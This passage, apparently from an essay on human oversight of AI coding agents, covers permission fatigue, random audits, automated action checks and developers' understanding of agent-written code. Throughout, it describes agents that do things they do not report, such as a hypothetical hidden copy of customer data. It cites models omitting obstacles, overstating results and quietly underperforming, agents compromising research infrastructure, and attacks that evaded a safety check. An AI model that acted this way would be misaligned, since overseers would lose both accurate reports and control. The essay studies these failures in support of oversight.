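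The drawback of limiting an agent's access is the upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolating an agent's tools safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. People under pressure tend to loosen the limits instead. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Limits also can't remove access that the job requires. The export has to read invoices and store files, so an agent could still misuse the data within the storage area it needs.

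### Ordinary defects and unreported behaviour

Unlike the hidden copy, the defects that tests and reviews normally look for make the software do its job badly. If the export drops the zeros from customer numbers, the accountant complains within days, so the company learns about the fault even if tests and reviews missed it. Each additional check also has a fair chance of finding the fault, because testers know what a correct file looks like.

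An agent may complete a task perfectly while also doing things it doesn't report. Customers then have nothing to complain about, so a year without complaints is little evidence that the agent reported everything it did. The rate of wrong changes that pass acceptance testing doesn't measure unreported behaviour either, because these changes count as correct.

The distinction doesn't depend on motive. The company would be equally unaware of the copies whether the agent saved them to help with debugging or hid them on purpose. But motive affects how reliable the agent's own account is. If the agent didn't think the copies were worth mentioning, it would probably answer truthfully when asked directly where the data goes.

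Several findings from autumn 2026 suggest that people can't treat an agent's account of its work as complete. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI had two models try to invent a method for training AI, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. OpenAI also found in November that one of its models did weaker work on some tasks without telling the people who had assigned them.

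These findings come from tests and unusual research work, so they don't measure how often an agent leaves something important out of its summary of an ordinary pull request. But they do weaken the case for the common shortcut of reading the summary closely and skimming the code. Every sentence in a summary can be accurate while the summary still omits something important, and a reviewer who only skims the code may miss it.

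Companies can require fuller explanations. The invoicing company could have the agent list every place where the export stores data, everything it did beyond the request, and every obstacle it met. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced omissions about obstacles. But the agent could still leave out the log folder, in good faith or not. The company therefore needs evidence from another source, such as a list of every file and database table that changed during a test export. A program can produce that list, but someone still has to read it and ask why the log folder grew.

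Audits go further by examining a few changes in depth. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to have finished a task, but the researchers checked the records and found that the result relied on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents secure the right to an incident's records and to an independent review, because an auditor can't reconstruct events that weren't recorded.

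If changes are chosen for audit at random, neither the agent nor a busy developer can tell which ones will get a close look. But random audits are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. Suppose the company merges 500 changes a month and audits ten, and an audit has an 80% chance of finding an unreported behaviour if the change contains one. If one change in ten contains such a behaviour, the company has a 57% chance of finding at least one case that month. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is 8% in a month and 62% over a year. By then the company would have merged about 60 such changes, and the audits would probably have found only one or two.

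### Approving without looking

Bainbridge wrote that automation leaves an operator to monitor the machine and, when something goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a summary of her paper, quotes her conclusion from studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively when very little happens. A more reliable machine gives the operator less to see, which makes monitoring harder. Passi and Singh expect the same with AI agents, because users relax when an agent is usually right.

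A code reviewer can leave a pull request until they are rested, while a plant operator has to respond to a chemical reactor as it runs. Bainbridge's warning therefore applies less to code review than to supervising an agent while it works.

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files, and users approved 97% of these requests. Careful users would have approved the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

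Anthropic therefore tested people's attention directly by paying for a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

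The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their company's live database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss because the stakes were equally low throughout.

Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-generated code also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

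Telemetry from late 2025 and early 2026 supports a more favourable view of experienced users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (one instruction and the work that follows it) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to stepping in when it matters. It argues that effective oversight requires being in a position to intervene, which is possible without approving every action.

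That is a reasonable standard, but the interruption figures don't show that users meet it. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping something dangerous wasn't among the five most common reasons. This may be because dangerous actions are rare or because users don't recognise them, and we can't tell which from the interruption rate.

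People do push back on material they can judge. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for permission requests. A user reviewing a plan in plain language makes one decision about the whole task, while a user reviewing commands full of abbreviations makes perhaps a hundred small ones. A company could therefore show people fewer and larger decisions. In a sample of actions from Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so at that rate someone supervising a thousand actions would have eight to consider. But a model classified the actions in that study, and a harmful action can look reversible, as saving a file to a log folder does.

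An independent automated check doesn't get tired. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and did equally well late in a session. The published numbers show that the testers would have added little. The check blocked 937 commands and missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so the two together would have blocked 89.6% instead of 89.0%. The check now reviews actions by default for most Claude Code users.

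The check has limits besides its error rate. It looks mainly for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and a copy in the company's own log folder is none of these. Most of the evidence for the check comes from Anthropic, which sells it, although outside testers took part. Attacks designed with the help of Apollo Research, an AI safety company, got past it 12% of the time before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions on important production systems. Given its experiment's results, that advice is useful only if reviewers see a handful of requests a day and have time to read them.

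### Understanding one's own system

Even with plenty of time, a developer can miss the problem in the line that saves the copy, because recognising it takes knowledge of the surrounding system. Bainbridge argued that operators build that knowledge by running the process themselves and seeing the results, which automation gives them fewer chances to do.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described how they supervise coding agents. They set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code difficult to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The researchers concluded that developers aim for efficient oversight rather than perfect oversight. This approach is a sensible use of limited attention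 for ordinary defects, but it fails completely for the hidden copy, because the tests pass. Most of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all used agents at least weekly. Less experienced users probably do worse.

Developers also now get their knowledge of the code from different sources. Anthropic's 2025 survey of its staff found that 42% used Claude every day to help understand existing code. Some said Claude's code took extra mental effort to understand because they hadn't written it themselves. Junior employees asked their colleagues fewer questions. At OpenAI, attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours that teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

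Asking an agent instead of a colleague saves time, and the agent's answer may be better than a tired colleague's. But a colleague explaining a log folder might add that half the company can read it. None of this measures how much understanding teams have lost, but it does mean a manager can't assume the developer responsible for a feature knows how it works.

Companies can find out by requiring explanations from people as well as agents. Before the export goes live, the responsible developer could explain to a colleague, without using an AI system, where customer data travels and when the program deletes it. A developer who can't answer has to look, and might find the log folder. Bodkin and colleagues propose this idea for AI research, and here it is extended to everyday software. It takes a lot of work, because the explanation is useful only if the developer has studied the system and the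 colleague knows enough to question its weak points. Doing this for every change would cancel out much of the time that agents save, so a company would have to reserve it for features that handle money, personal data or access. Even then, it would check only what the colleague asks about.

### Whether people can and will stop it

Power is the condition that these roles meet best, and people have used it on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that its training runs depended on, restored it with much tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted one model further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI's computing on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, while increased work on other models offset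 about 85% of the fall. Having other useful work presumably made the restriction easier to accept, an alternative that a small company doesn't have if its only feature for the quarter is the export.

In that case, people acted after they learned of the problem. Stopping an agent's work is mostly easy once someone recognises a problem, so the power to stop it doesn't make up for poor access to the facts. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

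Willingness is less certain than power. Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts, in which the person overseeing a system also has other goals that depend on it. The developer who assigned the export to an agent usually reviews the result first, and may have promised a customer that it would be ready on Friday. Expecting to explain a decision makes people more attentive, but someone who has to write a report after every refusal may start approving doubtful changes to avoid the paperwork. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, proposes making oversight work motivating and satisfying so that people are more likely to want to do it well. The developer would still face the Friday deadline, so the company could also give the final decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, and make refusing a change as easy as approving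 it.

Staged release and rollback make it easier to refuse a full release. A release manager with doubts can hold the feature at 1% of customers for another week instead of cancelling the launch. For ordinary defects, these are probably the best protections available, since they limit the damage from mistakes that people and tests have missed.

However, it depends on a sign that something is wrong. The hidden copies slow nothing down and produce no errors, so the rollout would go from 1% to all customers on schedule. If an engineer found the log folder six months later, a rollback could stop the program from making new copies that same afternoon, but the company would still have to find and delete about 60,000 old ones and work out who had opened them.
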